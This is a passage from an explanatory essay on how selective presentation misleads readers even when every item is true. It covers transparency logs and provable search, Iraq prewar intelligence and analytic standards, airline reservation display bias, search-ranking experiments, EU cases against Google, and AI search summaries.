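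A log can also sign a promise to include a certificate and then never include it. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no major browser that checks inclusion for itself. One reason is privacy, since asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. Google has a partial remedy. Chrome users who opt in send the promises they receive to a Google service that checks whether the logs kept them. According to Treitz's formal analysis, this kind of checking can remove the need to trust the log.

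The usual defence against split logs is to appoint witnesses, outside parties that countersign a log's root only if it is consistent with every root they have already signed for that log. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, uses three witnesses for a directory of encryption keys and requires signatures from two. Any two pairs of the three share a witness, so the directory can't get two conflicting histories countersigned unless one witness signs both. One of the three belongs to Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the directory, so the arrangement is weaker than it would be with three outsiders. Valsorda also had to add a check that the countersignatures were recent, because the log could otherwise have hidden new entries by serving an old root.

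Witnesses take effort to find, and some researchers would like to do without them. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) proposes that users compare roots with their contacts. Their messages usually travel through the server they are trying to check, which could alter them, so the protocol relies on signed messages and an occasional meeting in person. It guarantees that either everyone sees the same data or someone obtains proof of cheating. It assumes that all users are online in every round, so it isn't ready for use.

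Even an honest log with good witnesses can't prove that a search of it is complete. Entries are stored in order of arrival, so the records matching a search aren't next to each other, and adjacent entries can't be used to show that no match was left out. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* therefore tells anyone who checks a log to download all of it instead of relying on a search service. Valsorda and others are designing an index that would make search results provably complete.

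Witnesses countersign a log without reading its entries. As Transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs," so someone else has to judge whether the entries are true.

### Proving a ranking

Many systems score the records and show the top ten instead of returning everything that meets a condition. To check such a list, a user would have to confirm that the provider applied the agreed formula to every record it should have scored.

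A zero-knowledge proof can show that nothing was left out without disclosing the records. It is a short piece of data that convinces a reader that someone carried out a stated computation correctly on secret inputs. Fortune (2023) reports that computer scientist Daniel Kang made one for Twitter's ranking algorithm. The company had published the program but not the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it scores a tweet.

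*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for searches by meaning, in which software turns each document and query into a list of numbers and looks for the closest matches. The provider publishes a commitment to one version of its collection. This commitment works like the signed root of a hash tree. If a customer challenges a result, the provider must prove that the published procedure yields exactly those results on that version. The system is aimed at providers who might suppress unfavourable items about a sponsor or answer from an old copy. In one test, on a collection with room for 65,536 records, the proof took 24 seconds to produce and about a hundredth of a second to check. Producing it also needed 447 gigabytes of memory, so providers are unlikely to prove every answer, and the system produces proofs only on request.

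The proof shows that the provider followed the search procedure, but that procedure can miss relevant records. To save time, it searches only the most promising parts of the collection. On one standard test set of a million records, the 100 results returned did not include the best match in 48 per cent of queries. An ordinary version of the same search did about equally badly, so the cryptography didn't cause the misses. *Atlas* (2026) offers proofs for a search method that follows links between similar records and tends to miss fewer matches. It reports better results with less overhead than earlier provable systems.

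Qiu and colleagues also leave two problems for others to solve. A provider can refuse to produce a proof, and the customer needs a way to find out which commitment is current. For the second problem, they suggest a transparency log.

### The dashboard with every proof in place

Suppose the manufacturer records its inspection reports in a log with outside witnesses. The archive builds a signed tree of the reports, sorted by rating and then by date, and the dashboard attaches a proof of completeness to every list. The selection rule picks the ten most recent satisfactory reports.

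The proof succeeds because it checks the list only against the condition that somebody specified, as SOC 2 does when it tests whether output is "complete". In Pang's model, the user writes the query, so she knows what the answer covers. Here, a colleague limited the query to satisfactory reports without the buyer asking for that, and she may not know about the limit.

In this case, though, the proof would give her software a strong clue. In the sorted archive, the fifty satisfactory reports come first, and the ten on her screen are numbers 41 to 50. Number 51 is the oldest unsatisfactory report, and with the simple method the dashboard has to send it as a neighbour. If the archive also signs the total number of reports, as logs do, the software can work out that another 49 follow it. It could then tell the buyer that she is seeing ten of the fifty satisfactory reports and that there are also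 fifty unsatisfactory ones, but only if someone had programmed it to. A zero-knowledge proof would give the software only the list, because the method is designed to hide everything else.

A manager who found the filter too obvious could instead rank all 100 reports by a score designed to favour short reports or lenient inspectors. The proof would show that the ten on the screen have the highest scores. It would also prevent the manager from quietly changing the formula the week before a contract renewal, and an auditor who obtained the formula could confirm that it was the one in use. She would then have to decide whether the formula was fair, perhaps by testing how well its results represent the archive. In a search by meaning, the manager could leave the formula alone and slant the query, by having the dashboard search for "reliable deliveries" when the buyer clicks on the supplier's name.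 Qiu and colleagues take the query as given, so their proof would succeed here too.

No proof about the archive covers inspections that never entered it. If the manager ends the contracts of the three strictest inspectors, the log grows more slowly. If the supplier pays for 300 extra visits to its best production line, the log records them all. Tracing from invoices would reveal a report that someone failed to upload, but not a visit that never took place, because such a visit leaves no invoice. Similarly, even a provably complete search of the trial registries would have missed the vilazodone trials that had no registry number.

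The proofs also don't cover the wording on the screen. The hashes cover the reports, so the manager can put "Inspection history" above the ten favourable ones and every check would still pass. He could also replace the list with an average score and prove the arithmetic is right, but the average would still hide the burst valves. If the dashboard adds a green tick and the words "verified complete", the buyer may trust the screen more than she did when it had no proof.

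## Intelligence analysis

An intelligence analyst can't attach a proof of completeness to a briefing, because the reports contradict one another, many are secret, and the reader wants two pages and a conclusion. American agencies instead have written rules for drawing conclusions from reports, and employ people to check whether analysts follow them. The intelligence failure over Iraq strongly influenced these rules. In 2002 the American and British governments told the public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found the stockpiles after the invasion.

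Two parts of that story were false. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball made up his account of mobile germ-warfare laboratories, and somebody forged the papers describing a uranium deal with Niger. Better checks on sources and documents might have caught both. But the agencies' genuine assessments also reached the public in a misleading form, which those checks would not have prevented.

### The estimate and the white paper

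In September 2002, while Congress debated war, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the American intelligence agencies on a question. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates these estimates, issued a classified one on 1 October. Three days later the director of central intelligence published an unclassified white paper with almost the same key judgements. Senate staff later set the two side by side for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). These are some of the differences:

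| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | The agencies "judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some, and could use them "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Concealment | The agencies judge that they are seeing only part of Iraq's efforts | Iraq hides large parts of its efforts |
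| Drones | Probably for germ weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for germ weapons |
| Aluminium tubes | Evidence of a nuclear programme, but the Energy Department thinks they are probably not part of it | Most specialists think they are for a nuclear programme, but "some" disagree |

The tubes were the main physical evidence that Iraq was building a bomb. According to the New York Times, the agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 of them, made of a very hard alloy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were probably for something else, such as ordinary rockets.

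The classified estimate attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies". That majority depended on two agencies that collect intercepts and satellite images but don't weigh evidence from all sources. The four that do were split two against two. The white paper omitted the Energy Department's name and called the dissenters "some" specialists, so a reader could easily have taken them for a few individuals.

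Similarly, Air Force intelligence had the main responsibility for analysing the drones, but the white paper's drafters cut its dissent altogether. The phrase about attacks on the US homeland also left out a condition. The estimate discussed such attacks mostly as something Iraq might try if its government expected to be destroyed.

None of the reasons the drafters gave involved fooling the public. The official who oversaw the white paper had told his staff to avoid "we" because he didn't know whose name would be on the cover, and "we" might refer to nobody. He thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was a judgement. That is a poor excuse, because a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Officials also said they never described disagreements between agencies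 in unclassified papers, because Iraq could use rockets as a cover story if it learned that an American agency believed the rocket theory. This argument is serious but seems weak here, since the white paper already mentioned that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons.

A security auditor would have found little wrong. Officials with the authority to declassify the judgements had done so, and nobody had tampered with the estimate. The declassified wording differed from the estimate's, but nobody had promised an exact copy.

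Readers of an accurate white paper would still have read that Iraq probably had these weapons, because the estimate itself was badly wrong. But they would have been less sure of it and would have known that the experts on the tubes and the drones disagreed with the majority.

Caveats had already started to disappear inside the classified estimate. A CIA biological weapons analyst told Senate staff that its opening statement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was firmer than the text behind it. A State Department analyst said the same of the key judgements in general, and added that many readers never get past them. The certainty grew when analysts summarised the estimate, and grew again when officials condensed that summary.

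The articles on Iraq in the President's Daily Brief were worse. The WMD Commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, saw some of them and reported in March 2005 that they had overstated the case for a revived weapons programme through "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data". Repetition can mislead even when the data are sound. If the valve buyer read one favourable inspection report on three mornings and took it for three inspections, she would multiply her odds by 1.6 three times, a total factor of about 4.1, when the evidence justified only 1.6.

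The British government also published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, in September 2002, drawing on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed it two years later. He found that its language may have left readers thinking there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was, and called the lack of warnings about the intelligence's limits a serious weakness (RFE/RL, 2004). In a passage later quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Butler wrote that most of the reports behind the assessments were inferential because Britain's spies had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes.

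As a remedy, the front page of every British assessment now has a box describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it, according to testimony to the inquiry by John Scarlett, who had chaired the committee (Iraq Inquiry, *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*). A similar box would help the valve buyer, provided that someone other than the person who wrote the selection rule filled it in.

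### Who did the selecting

Official inquiries mostly blamed the analysts. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts into changing their judgements on Iraqi weapons. The Silberman–Robb commission, quoted in AlterNet's *We Told You So* (2005), reported that the analysts it asked "universally agreed" that pressure had never made them alter a judgement. A Slate reviewer found this conclusion laughable and thought the commission's own account of the aluminium tubes refuted it. Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to the Acronym Institute's summary, and called any blame collective.

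Between 2000 and 2005 Paul Pillar coordinated the American agencies' joint analysis of the Near East and South Asia, a post known as national intelligence officer. After retiring, he accused the Bush administration of "cherry-picking" to justify a decision it had already made, according to Outside the Beltway's *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq*. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he distinguished the public use of intelligence from any effect on the agencies' own work. On public use, he described policymakers making "a highly selective use" of reports, many of them raw, meaning that no analyst had yet weighed them against the other intelligence.

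Pillar and the inquiries could therefore both be right, because a policymaker who picks the reports he likes does not need to pressure analysts. The Senate committee postponed examining whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence, and it finished that part only in 2008. It then found that the intelligence available at the time did not support several specific claims by the administration, according to *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Crail, 2008).

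In *What They Want to Hear*, former CIA analyst Julia Curlee (2026) defines cherry-picking as going around the analysts' process while leaving it intact. She also describes a smaller case from Baghdad in 2005, when a general about to brief the president used her laptop to delete a graph of rising attacks from her slides. She printed what was left. The briefing could mislead even if everything on the remaining slides was true.

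The clearest dispute over selection before the Iraq war concerned terrorism. In June 2002 the CIA's Counterterrorism Center published a paper on Iraq and al-Qaida, drawing on a decade of reports. A note at the front called its approach "purposefully aggressive" in seeking connections. A senior CIA official had asked for this approach to see what the evidence would yield if stretched to the maximum. The agency's Near East office, which relied only on well-supported reports, thought the note didn't convey how far the two offices disagreed. Readers could tell that the paper favored finding connections, but not how much of its evidence a more cautious analyst would have discarded.

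Some Pentagon officials thought the paper too timid. An analyst on loan to the Defense Department's policy office recommended reading it "for content only" and ignoring the CIA's interpretation. That August the office briefed the defence secretary with slides listing contacts between Iraq and al-Qaida and one criticising the agencies' methods. When the office gave the briefing at the CIA, it left out that slide.

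Pillar had critics too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* (2006) doubted that cherry-picking was common, and had to add a correction noting that the CIA had cleared one of the most disputed lines, about uranium from Africa. Danielle Pletka, in the Los Angeles Times' *It's no secret*, accused the administration's critics at the CIA of handpicking intelligence themselves. Awkwardly for Pillar, the official who told Senate staff that he had kept "we" out of the white paper was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, which was Pillar's old job.

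### True reports as bait

An enemy can slant evidence before it reaches analysts by choosing which true facts to let them collect. Britain did this to Germany in the Second World War through an operation called the Double Cross system. MI5, the British security service, caught German spies in Britain and persuaded many to work for it. A committee under John Masterman, an Oxford historian, decided what each spy could send to Germany. The Germans would have dropped a spy who sent nothing of value, so the committee released accurate facts that could do little harm, because the Germans already knew them, could easily find them out, or would get them too late.

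The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. In the autumn of 1942 he wrote to the Germans about a convoy that had left Scotland painted in Mediterranean colours, on its way to the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but the British made sure it arrived too late to be useful. The Germans regretted the delay and praised the report.

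In June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Pujol used the trust he had built up to report that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks, though historians disagree about how much of that was Pujol's doing. The Calais message was a lie, so the operation as a whole went beyond semantic manipulation. The convoy letter was a purer case because what it described was true, yet it misled the Germans about whose side its author was on.

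The Semantic Hacking Project later proposed rating sources by their past accuracy as one countermeasure, but this would have made things worse. Suppose a German officer gives even odds that a spy is loyal. He expects loyal spies to be right 80 per cent of the time and spies under British control 40 per cent. Each correct report doubles the odds, so after five he puts them at 32 to 1 in favour of loyalty. But the British decide how often a spy under their control is right. If they make it 80 per cent, the five reports are no evidence of loyalty.

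### Directive 203

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. The law also required the director's office (ODNI) to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence is objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources. ODNI turned these criteria into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and rewrote as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive is the closest thing in government to a standard for auditing the meaning of information.

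The directive has five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine further standards of "tradecraft", the working methods of analysts. Four of the nine would have changed the white paper:

- Analysts should explain the uncertainty behind their main judgements, including gaps in their knowledge. The drafters had cut the admission that the agencies knew little about Iraq's chemical stockpile.
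- They should separate what their sources reported from what they assume or judge. Taking out "we judge" had blurred the two.
- They should acknowledge significant evidence against their conclusion as well as for it.
- They should tell readers about significant differences between agencies. On the tubes and drones, that would have meant the Energy Department and the Air Force.

The remaining five cover sources, alternative explanations, relevance to the reader, accuracy and the use of charts. Under the one on sources, analysts should consider "possible denial and deception". That is the right question about a spy like Pujol, but raising it doesn't show whether he is deceiving them.

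ODNI also gave words for probability fixed ranges, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". An analyst may not put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. In the valve case, "the supplier is probably sound, but we have read only ten of 100 reports" would give the buyer most of the information her dashboard doesn't show.

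Every agency must evaluate its own finished products, using the tradecraft standards as the core criteria, and report on these evaluations to ODNI each year. ODNI also runs reviews across all the agencies. It chooses subjects or regions for the year, rates products against common criteria, sends its findings to Congress and the agencies, and selects good examples for training. Raters grade products on each standard, from poor to excellent. When the philosopher van Gelder examined the scale in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), the document describing it did not appear to be public.

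It isn't clear how much the marks mean. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. If two raters disagree about whether a paper deals fairly with contrary evidence, its mark depends partly on who read it.

Omission is a harder problem, because a rater has to go back to the underlying reports to find what an author left out, as with the valve archive. The Senate committee's inquiry did this, but it took more work than an agency can do for each paper it publishes. In June 2003 the agencies sent nineteen volumes, about 15,000 pages, of assessments and the reporting underneath them. Staff read these and in October asked specifically for any reports that contradicted the agencies' conclusions. The agencies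 replied that they were working on it and had meanwhile found six more volumes in support. The contrary material arrived in late November. The staff made almost 100 requests and interviewed more than 200 people, and the White House still refused to show them the President's Daily Briefs.

The directive also applies only to the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's policy office wasn't one, so the standards wouldn't cover its slides on al-Qaida even today. They don't cover a president's speech either.

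### The ombudsman

Analysts often know what somebody left out, so the system gives them an ombudsman to tell. The CIA has had one for politicisation since 1992. Four days after the paper on Iraq and al-Qaida came out, someone complained to that ombudsman in confidence that it was misleading because it didn't make clear that the Near East office had not agreed to it. ODNI's ombudsman serves all the agencies, counsels analysts, arbitrates and can open an inquiry. Analysts outside ODNI must first try their own agency's procedures, unless they think that would expose them.

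Barry Zulauf held the ODNI post from 2018 to 2021. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (Zulauf, 2021) describes an inquiry into analysis of Russian and Chinese interference in the 2020 election. Almost all the analysts who came forward had asked their own managers for help and got none. Zulauf compared officials' public statements with the written assessments and concluded that senior officials had misrepresented the assessments. He told the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe and others had broken the law and the directive. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter ready, but Ratcliffe sent the report on without changes.

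That inquiry worked because the ombudsman could see both the assessments and the public version, and because Ratcliffe allowed the findings to be released. Zulauf also wrote that surveys and evaluations found politicisation to be rare, but surveys can only count the cases that analysts notice and are willing to report.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has used the language of analytic standards to criticize intelligence agencies' work. The CIA reviewed the 2016 assessment that Russia had interfered in that year's election and found a rushed timetable, uneven access to secret material and too much involvement by agency heads. Curlee accepts that the review identified real problems, but points out that a bipartisan Senate committee had examined and upheld the assessment.

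In February 2026 Ratcliffe, now director of the CIA, retracted or ordered substantial revisions to 19 reports. The CIA (2026) announced that they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics. A presidential advisory board had picked them from hundreds published over the previous decade. The agency released three, on white extremist women, gay activists in the Middle East and shortages of contraceptives. These three date from the Biden, Obama and first Trump administrations (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) argues that the report on extremist women was sound and that later events supported it. The public can judge only the three released reports, and would need to see those the board passed over to tell whether it applied the same standard to all of them.

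Another dispute was over a conclusion by the National Intelligence Council. In January 2025 the White House asked the council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Such a finding would have helped to justify deportations under a 1798 law. Curlee, then on the White House staff, passed on the request. The council concluded that Venezuela's government had not. By Curlee's account, an aide to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" this. The standards gave him grounds to refuse, but Curlee says Gabbard removed him when he did.

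The ombudsman depends on the same chain of command, because the post is inside ODNI and reports to one of its deputy directors. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an acting director removed about 50 ODNI staff within days in June 2026. The CIA's ombudsman still surveys staff every year, and the number worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump's return, according to an article in *The Atlantic* quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). The CIA has not published the survey. The journalist relied on people who described it to him, and he didn't know how many employees had answered, so the reported finding is a selection from records that outsiders can't check.

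The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Betts observes in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that partisans on both sides now call the agencies politicised, and a directive that each side can quote against the other will not settle the dispute.

In July 2026 the argument moved from finished assessments to raw reports. The president gave a televised address alleging that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House declassified a large set of documents that a task force had picked from the archives. The agencies had jointly concluded that China "did not intend to try to affect the election". According to Curlee, one three-page CIA note in the release had no date, serial number, author's office or description of sources. Directive 203 calls for a description of sources, and an ordinary provenance check would also have flagged the note. Curlee wants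 Congress to require a date and an originating office on every intelligence document the government releases. Readers could then trace a released report to the office that produced it, but they would still not know which reports the task force had read and left in the archive.

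## Search ranking

A list can influence what its reader chooses without leaving anything out. US airlines showed this in the late 1970s, when they began putting their computer reservation systems into travel agents' offices. An agent typed in a route and date, the screen listed flights from many airlines, and the agent booked one. According to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), the two largest systems, United's Apollo and American's Sabre, handled 70 per cent of the domestic airline revenue that travel agents booked. In many cities, especially smaller ones, a single system handled more than 70 per cent.

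The flights, times and fares on the screen were genuine, but the airline that owned the reservation system had its own flights listed first. Suppose United owns the system, and twelve flights go from Chicago to Denver on the day a customer wants to travel. The system lists all twelve, six to a screen. If United's six fill the first screen, an agent with a customer waiting will probably book one of them, and may never see that a rival's flight leaves at a better hour.

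Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that the preferential display of American's flights was the reason for building Sabre. How much the display order was worth is harder to establish. A 1983 analysis for United concluded that giving an agent Apollo instead of another airline's system would raise United's revenues by 13 per cent, but that figure covers every advantage of owning the system, not just the order of the flights. United later argued that only about half of the increase was new business, and that the rest was sales it would otherwise have lost to the other system's owner. GAO thought the evidence too weak to settle the amount.

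### The display rules

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, adopted rules against display bias in 1984. A reservation system could no longer use an airline's identity, directly or indirectly, to rank flights. It had to apply the same criteria to every airline and disclose the criteria and their weights to anyone who asked.

These rules are unusually easy to audit with the kind of swap that would have exposed the supplier dashboard. If an auditor exchanges the airlines' names and the order changes, the system is using identity. This test would miss a system that favours connections through its owner's hub airport, because the order would stay the same whatever the airlines were called, but the word "indirectly" covers that case.

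Other airlines said that the screens were still biased, and GAO (1992) looked at possible bias towards an airline that ran its internal reservations on the same system it supplied to agents. Aviation Week's *Airlines, CRS Vendors Contest Proposed Rules On Display Bias* reports that small airlines also believed the displays favoured their larger competitors. Part of the dispute was that many systems ranked connections on one airline above those that switched airlines, which suits passengers worried about their luggage but also airlines with large networks. In 1997 the Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, required each system to offer at least one display without that preference. It added that it could pursue other "editing and ranking abuses" under its general powers against deceptive practices (Federal Register, 1997).

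By 2004 the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and passengers were buying more tickets on the airlines' own websites. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) therefore let most of the rules lapse that January. The department kept the ban on display bias until 31 July to give the industry time to prepare, because it expected that systems might well bias their displays once they were free to, and that they might sell the bias to airlines. Bias that a system sells is probably harder to spot than bias towards an owner, because outsiders don't know who has paid.

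The European Union kept its code of conduct, which requires neutral displays and openness about ranking criteria. A4E, a lobby group for European airlines, lists both among the code's key safeguards. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed repealing the code as part of a new regulation on booking journeys that combine several kinds of transport. The new regulation would also require products to be displayed neutrally. The proposal was still under deliberation when a public consultation opened in June (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on multimodal booking* (2026)).

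### Experiments on undecided voters

Airline screens changed what agents booked, but changing what people believe may be harder. The best-known attempt to measure how search rankings affect beliefs is Epstein and Robertson's 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. They ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The experiments were double-blind, so neither the participants nor the staff dealing with them knew who was in which group.

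In the early experiments, Americans read about the 2010 contest for prime minister of Australia, which few of them knew anything about. They said whom they would vote for, spent up to fifteen minutes with a mock search engine, and then answered again. The search engine returned thirty results on five pages, all linking to real web pages. One group saw the pages that favoured Julia Gillard first, another saw those that favoured Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw the two kinds mixed together. Everyone could open all thirty, so only the order differed between groups.

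Epstein and Robertson reported that a slanted order of search results could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more. The percentage is relative, so if fifty of a hundred undecided voters favour Gillard at first, a 20 per cent shift raises the number to sixty. Participants sometimes noticed the slant, but the researchers could hide it by moving one result for the other candidate into the top few. A curator who includes two bad inspection reports among ten uses the same method to hide a biased selection.

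The paper also calculates how close an election would have to be for such a shift to decide it. If 80 per cent of an electorate of a million are online and a tenth of those are undecided, there are 80,000 undecided voters. If they split evenly, 40,000 favour each candidate. A 20 per cent shift moves 8,000 from one side to the other, which changes the gap between the candidates by 16,000 votes, or 1.6 percentage points. Many elections are closer than that. But this calculation assumes that all 80,000 use the slanted search engine and that nothing they see afterwards undoes its effect.

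Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 with 3,600 people in 39 countries and added warnings. Without a warning, preferences shifted by 39 per cent, close to the 37 per cent in the earlier online experiment. An alert that the ranking was biased cut the shift to 22 per cent, and a more detailed alert cut it to 14 per cent. The shift disappeared only when the results alternated between the candidates. Even readers who were warned about the bias didn't fully correct for it, so labels alone may not be enough to stop semantic manipulation.

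Tim Draws and colleagues (2021), an independent team, got a different result. They recruited people with mild opinions on five debated topics and showed each a set of results that was balanced overall, with one of three degrees of slant in the order. Participants' opinions changed by about the same amount whatever the order. The team did find signs that people moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. Order may matter mainly by affecting which pages people read, and it may have less effect on people who look through the whole list or already have an opinion.

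None of this shows that a real search engine has swung an election. In an article for ProMarket, Epstein claims that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of "upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. He also presented the 2015 paper to a Senate subcommittee in *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023). The experiments, which used a mock search engine, show what a slanted ranking could do to someone with little other information. They can't show that Google slants its rankings towards candidates, which his claim about elections also requires.

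A 2023 study in *Nature* by Robertson and colleagues compared the news sites in people's Google results with the sites they visited during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. People visited more sites that matched their own politics, and more unreliable sites, than Google had shown them. This doesn't rule out an effect of ranking, but it suggests that laboratory experiments, where everyone starts undecided and uses the same thirty pages, leave out much that affects real users, including their existing politics.

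### Google Shopping

The stronger evidence about Google concerns its price-comparison service. Independent comparison sites depend on Google's search engine for visitors. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own service. Google displayed that service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the results. Its algorithms also demoted rival sites but exempted its own service. The best-placed rival appeared, on average, on page four.

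The investigators could make this case without deciding which comparison site was best. They analysed 5.2 terabytes of actual search results, from about 1.7 billion searches, to establish where each service appeared. They then found that, on desktop computers, the ten results on the first page got about 95 per cent of all clicks, while the first result on page two got about 1 per cent.

The Commission cited tests indicating that relevance alone doesn't explain why people click on the top result. Moving the same page from first to third place cut its clicks by about half. The Commission also found that particular demotions coincided with sudden falls in traffic to certain rivals, of 85 per cent in Britain and up to 92 per cent in Germany.

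Google lost its final appeal at the EU's Court of Justice in September 2024. The dispute then moved to whether the abuse had stopped. In June 2026 Google told a tribunal that its remedy had ended the disadvantage to rival shopping sites (Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*).

A newer law, the Digital Markets Act, flatly prohibits the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million under this law. Its decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. The Commission announced this fine and a separate one over Google's app store in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which describes the methods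 as placing Google's services at the top of the page and giving them better visuals and filters.

Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out the test that the Commission applied. It requires that Google offer a service that is distinct from search and appears in the results, that other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there, and that Google treat its own service better. For example, someone who searches for "play solitaire" gets a box with a game that Google's programmers wrote, while other companies' games appear as ordinary links.

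Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google changed its European results page on 8 September. A specialised search engine, such as a hotel-booking site, now comes first, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants, without features such as live prices. The Commission had said in July that it would monitor the changes. On the same day, a joint statement from industry groups, CER's *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), described "how compliance will work in practice" as unresolved.

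### Whether any order is neutral

Google says the new page makes search worse for Europeans and boosts "online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses". Stanciuc points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google. Still, the complaint has some merit, because a hotel that used to appear above the booking sites now appears below them. At least from that hotel's point of view, regulators introduced a new bias when they removed the old one.

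James Grimmelmann, an American law professor, argued in his 2010 essay *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* that people use a search engine because it treats websites unequally, ranking useful ones above useless ones. Every change to the ranking moves some websites down, and their owners can call it biased. Grimmelmann argued that none of the principles campaigners had proposed, such as equal treatment, objectivity and transparency, gave regulators a workable rule. An American court had already gone further in 2003. Search King, an advertising company, had sued Google for lowering its score, and the court held that the scores were opinions protected by the constitution.

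If this is right, there is no one true order, but an auditor can compare a ranking with what the operator told users it would do. A travel site that offers to sort flights by price but lists its owner's $310 fare above a rival's $290 fare isn't doing what it told users it would do. But two sites that both promise the "best" flights may weigh price against journey time differently, and preferring one site's order to the other's is a matter of opinion.

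A site that promises the "best" flights but secretly adds a bonus to the scores of its owner's flights is difficult to audit. Any single list it produces could be an honest opinion, so the auditor has to examine the ranking rule or test it by swapping the airlines' names. She then asks whether the operator would be willing to tell users about the factor she finds. An operator can publicly defend a preference for short journeys, but users would stop trusting the list if they heard about a bonus for the owner's flights.

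Grimmelmann's 2014 article *Speech Engines* compares a search engine to an adviser and argues that it owes its users loyalty. An adviser may hold unusual opinions, but may not recommend one thing while believing that another would serve the client better. Google's demotions failed a similar test because Google applied them to rivals and exempted itself. In the voting experiments, participants thought they were using an ordinary search engine, but the results were ranked by how much they helped one candidate.

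Like the dashboard's audit, the test is weak because operators write their own statements of purpose. A search company could promise "results and services we think you will like", and almost any order would fit that promise. The airline rules avoided this problem because the regulator chose which factor to forbid. The Digital Markets Act does much the same by forbidding gatekeepers to favour themselves.

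### Answers in place of links

Search engines increasingly write an answer above the links. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long. Most summaries cited three or more sources, but people clicked on one of those sources in only 1 per cent of visits to a page with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

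Someone who distrusts a ranked list can scroll down it, and the investigators in the shopping case could count positions. A 67-word summary has no lower results, so a website either contributes to it or doesn't, and almost nobody checks which sources it used. The software also chooses the summary's wording and emphasis, whereas websites choose their own in an ordinary list.

Website owners can influence these answers too. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), Aggarwal and colleagues edited web pages and measured how much of an AI-written answer drew on each page, giving more weight to text near the start. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's share by up to 40 per cent. Adding references more than doubled the share for pages ranked fifth in the ordinary results, while top-ranked pages lost about 30 per cent of theirs on average. A small firm with a good page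 may gain from this, but so will anyone who can afford to have hundreds of pages rewritten, and the added quotations and statistics can all be genuine.

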